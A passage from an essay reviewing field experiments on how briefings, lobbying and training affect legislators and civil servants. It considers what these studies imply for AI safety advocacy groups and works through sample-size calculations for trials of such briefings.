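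Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health. Legislators in some states received figures on what maltreatment cost their own state. They opened 22.8 per cent of the first emails, compared with 14.8 per cent for emails with local figures but no costs and 18.5 per cent for emails with national figures. The cost figures raised the open rate among Democrats but not Republicans. They did not lead more legislators to open the policy brief or ask for a consultation, both of which required some effort.

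Even the difference in opened emails is doubtful. The researchers assigned whole states instead of individuals to groups, to stop legislators in different groups from sharing messages. A trial designed this way may in effect have only 50 participants, one per state, even if it includes thousands of legislators. When the researchers accounted for similarities among legislators in the same state, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

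### The same facts from a staffer and from an advocate

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment that Adam Zelizer ran with a legislative caucus, using bills about military veterans. A caucus staffer briefed 76 members of a state legislature individually, each on four bills drawn at random from a list of 16. Zelizer could therefore compare how the same member acted on bills the staffer had explained and on bills the staffer had left out.

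Legislators put their names to 8.1 per cent of the bills they had not been briefed on and 13.5 per cent of those they had. The staffer giving the briefings pointed out a drafting error in one bill, and legislators briefed on that bill were less likely to support it. They were evidently responding to the content of the briefings, not just being agreeable to a visitor. Legislators who had not been briefed on a bill were also more likely to sponsor it if the person they shared an office with had been.

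The briefings mostly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to agree. Those unlikely to support a bill stayed unconvinced, which left the chamber more divided. If AI briefings work the same way, ControlAI's meetings in Britain could have produced the signatures it gathered, but those signatures would be little evidence about ministers who disagree. An advocate who briefs a whole parliament might gain active supporters without reducing the opposition.

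In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether it matters who gives the briefing. They had either a staffer or an outside advocate present the same information on veterans' bills. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and knew many members. In three further experiments in another state, lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators on education funding and asked for a supportive tweet.

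| Legislature | Who gave the information | Support without it | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Southern state, 2016 | Legislative staffer, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Northeastern state, 2016 | A college's lobbyist, by email | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northeastern state, 2017 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% |
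| Northeastern state, 2018 | Head of a colleges' association, by email | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists made legislators more supportive. The staffer seemed to do much better, partly because the staffer's meetings happened to cover two bills that were popular anyway. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the staffer's effect shrank from about ten points to four, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance. They conclude that legislators trust staffers more than outsiders, which their results suggest but don't establish.

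This result should worry organisations like ControlAI more than any other here. The citizen advocate had good information, a personal connection to the subject and a meeting with nearly everyone he approached. Few politicians would want to oppose the bills he supported, yet his lobbying had no success. But he lobbied after the bills were written, whereas ControlAI offered MPs a new subject and later a draft bill. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators decide what to work on and what a bill should say.

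They also cite an experiment in which lobbying changed legislators' positions only when the lobbyist took a staffer to dinner instead of visiting the office. This result may support the advice García Martínez's colleague gave her to order a coffee. However, an official bound by hospitality rules could not accept the dinner, and such dinners bring the advocate closer to the sort of relationship that makes outsiders suspicious.

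In a 2012 survey of 862 American state legislators, only 6 per cent reported that testimony at hearings changes their vote, according to the Brown School's *Legislative Decision-Making can be Influenced by Testimony*. Most said that it made them more aware of an issue or led them to take some action, such as looking into it further. They gave the most credit to knowledgeable and unbiased witnesses.

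Politicians may not notice what influences them, or may not like to admit that a stranger changed their mind, so 6 per cent could be too low. If the figure is roughly right, the hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament will have changed few votes directly. They could still have prompted members to read about the subject or ask their staff to do so.

*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment on state legislators, which found that most did not care to learn what the public thinks. ControlAI and CeSIA both show opinion polls to politicians, but a poll may be more useful as something a politician can quote after deciding to act than as a reason to act.

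### Teaching officials to judge evidence

A training course lasts far longer than a briefing and can aim to change how officials think about many decisions. Each year about 15,000 people sit the entrance examination for Pakistan's senior civil service, and the roughly 200 who pass attend a national academy. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen ran a course for nearly all of one year's entrants, whom they call deputy ministers (*Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, 2021).

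The officials said which of two books they preferred, and a lottery then decided which one they got. One was *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to telling cause from coincidence in data. The other was *Mindsight*, a self-help book that served as a placebo. Both groups watched lectures by an author of their book, wrote two essays and discussed the material in a workshop. The course counted for 5 per cent of their academy mark, which affects their later postings, so they had good reason to take it seriously.

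Six months later, the officials who had studied statistics rated quantitative evidence 50 per cent more important than the placebo group did. They also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national examinations on research methods and public policy. They were willing to spend four times as much public money as the placebo group on a trial of a policy, but half as much on a study that showed only a correlation.

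Mehmood and colleagues then asked the officials to choose between two policies the government was considering, giving children deworming pills or building computer labs in schools. They described a trial in which deworming had raised people's earnings years later, and let the officials choose again. Among those trained in statistics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent, while the share in the placebo group, which read the same evidence, did not change. The increase came entirely from trained officials who had underestimated the effect of the pills.

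The choice was an exercise and committed nobody to buying pills. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer also entered the experiment in a public register of trials more than a year after their paper, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2022), appeared, which left them some freedom in deciding which results to stress. Still, the result suggests that the same evidence can be useless to one official and decisive for another, depending on what they have learned beforehand.

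The same team also tried to change officials' values. In *Altruism in governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) taught junior officials in Pakistan that empathy is useful, which raised their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. Their blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. A course can apparently change how much officials care about other people's welfare, which is closer to influencing their worldview than any tax letter is. Officials took the course through the civil service's own academy, so they did not have to join anything.

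### Good news, bad news and uncertainty

An official who hears new evidence should give it more weight the more precise it is. The standard rule for combining an old belief with a new result is

new belief = old belief + k × (new result − old belief), where k = old variance ÷ (old variance + variance of the new result).

Variance measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 4 points, with a variance of 4, and a study then reports 10 points. If the study is precise, with a variance of 1, k is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the official should now expect 8.8 points. If the study is imprecise, with a variance of 16, k is 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 0.2, and the official should expect 5.2 points.

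Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared how people update their beliefs with this rule. Their participants were officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where 162 of 526 eligible people took part. The participants responded too little to differences in precision, and changed their beliefs more after good news about a programme than after bad. Together, these tendencies could lead them to expect almost 10 per cent more from a programme than they would under the rule. The officials started with higher expectations than the researchers and were more confident in them, despite knowing less about the programmes.

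Claims about AI risk are very imprecise. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent and Yampolskiy's 99.999 per cent are judgements, and neither comes from a study with a known margin of error. Officials who neglect uncertainty may treat such a number as a measurement. Vivalt and Coville found that people judged precision better when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw a confidence interval, so an advocate might do better to report how many tests a model took and how many it failed.

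Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among Brazilian officials. Such a preference would favour companies that promise benefits over advocates who warn of disaster, although hearing that a school programme disappointed is very different from hearing that AI might kill everyone.

### How many officials a trial needs

Suppose that 30 per cent of legislators would vote for some AI safety amendment without a briefing, and that a briefing raises this to 40 per cent. A researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if briefings do nothing. The number needed in each group is

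n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356.

The 0.35 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5 per cent false-alarm risk and 80 per cent power. Two groups of 356 make 712 people, so the trial would be too small even if all 650 members of the House of Commons took part.

| Effect on a starting rate of 30% | Officials in each group | Total |
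|---|---|---|
| Up 20 points, everyone attends | 93 | 186 |
| Up 10 points, everyone attends | 356 | 712 |
| Up 5 points, everyone attends | 1,377 | 2,754 |
| Up 10 points for those who attend, but only 38% do | about 2,370 | about 4,750 |

The last row uses the Brazilian attendance rate. If 62 per cent of invited legislators stay away, the difference between the groups falls to less than four points, and the trial needs nearly seven times as many people. ControlAI could still learn something by briefing parliamentarians in random order, but it could reliably detect only a very large effect on their votes.

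Legislators also talk to each other, which makes the two groups more alike. ControlAI wants them to, because it hopes each signature will make the next MP feel safer signing. The more this works, the more a trial within one parliament will underestimate the campaign's effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomizing whole legislatures, as Purtle and colleagues did, but then they need many of them.

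Zelizer obtained 1,216 observations from only 76 legislators by drawing several bills at random for each one. An AI safety group could use the same design with topics to get more information from fewer people. It might brief each legislator on two topics drawn at random from a list of six, such as loss of control, cyberattacks or whistleblower protection, and then count that legislator's statements and actions on all six.

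### What carries over to AI risk

The Brazilian result is a poor guide to what a briefing on superintelligence would achieve. Several trials had shown that reminder letters work, and they were cheap enough and simple enough for a mayor to order without asking anyone. Limits on AI are disputed and costly, and nobody has run a trial of a treaty. A backbencher, diplomat or colonel who is fully convinced must still persuade many others. Even with the advantages of reminder letters, the session in Brasília led about one attending mayor in ten to adopt the policy, so advocates should expect less from a single meeting about a ban.

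Some requests are more like the letter, in that an official who is persuaded can act alone. A minister's adviser can add a question to a questionnaire, and a procurement officer can ask for one more test before buying a system. Trials of briefings would be most informative on requests like these. They would show whether the argument itself persuades officials, though not whether anyone can win over a government.

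Trials are also badly suited to engagement that depends on a handful of officials. Orpheus thought that finding about four well-placed staffers justified two months in Washington. A trial of 356 people could not detect a change in four of them, who make up just over 1 per cent of the group. Trials cannot test CeSIA's work with the three or four people who matter in a government, and dated drafts and emails will remain the best evidence for it.

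A trial could separate the effect of briefings from the effect of shocks. If someone had randomly chosen in 2025 which congressional offices to brief, Jacob Coxon's warning the following September would have reached briefed and unbriefed offices on the same day, so any difference in how they responded would have come from the briefings. A trial with all 535 members' offices could have detected a difference of about 12 points.

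Research on officials and AI has not got this far. The survey experiments on military officers and security experts measured trust in weapons and choices in a fictional crisis. One of the economists behind the Pakistani courses has preregistered a trial of AI training for policymakers in a developing country, but the training may not cover loss of control.

American state legislatures are the most promising place to start. They have 7,383 members, enough for every row of the table, and California's SB-53 shows that a state can pass a law on advanced AI. A researcher could brief one group of legislators on loss of control and another on an ordinary AI problem, such as fraud, with the same speaker and for the same length of time. Any difference between the groups would then come from the argument rather than from the attention they received. To test the finding of Camp and colleagues, legislative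 staff could give half the briefings and a campaign group the other half. The researcher should publish the list of outcomes before the first meeting and count everyone invited, including those who never reply.
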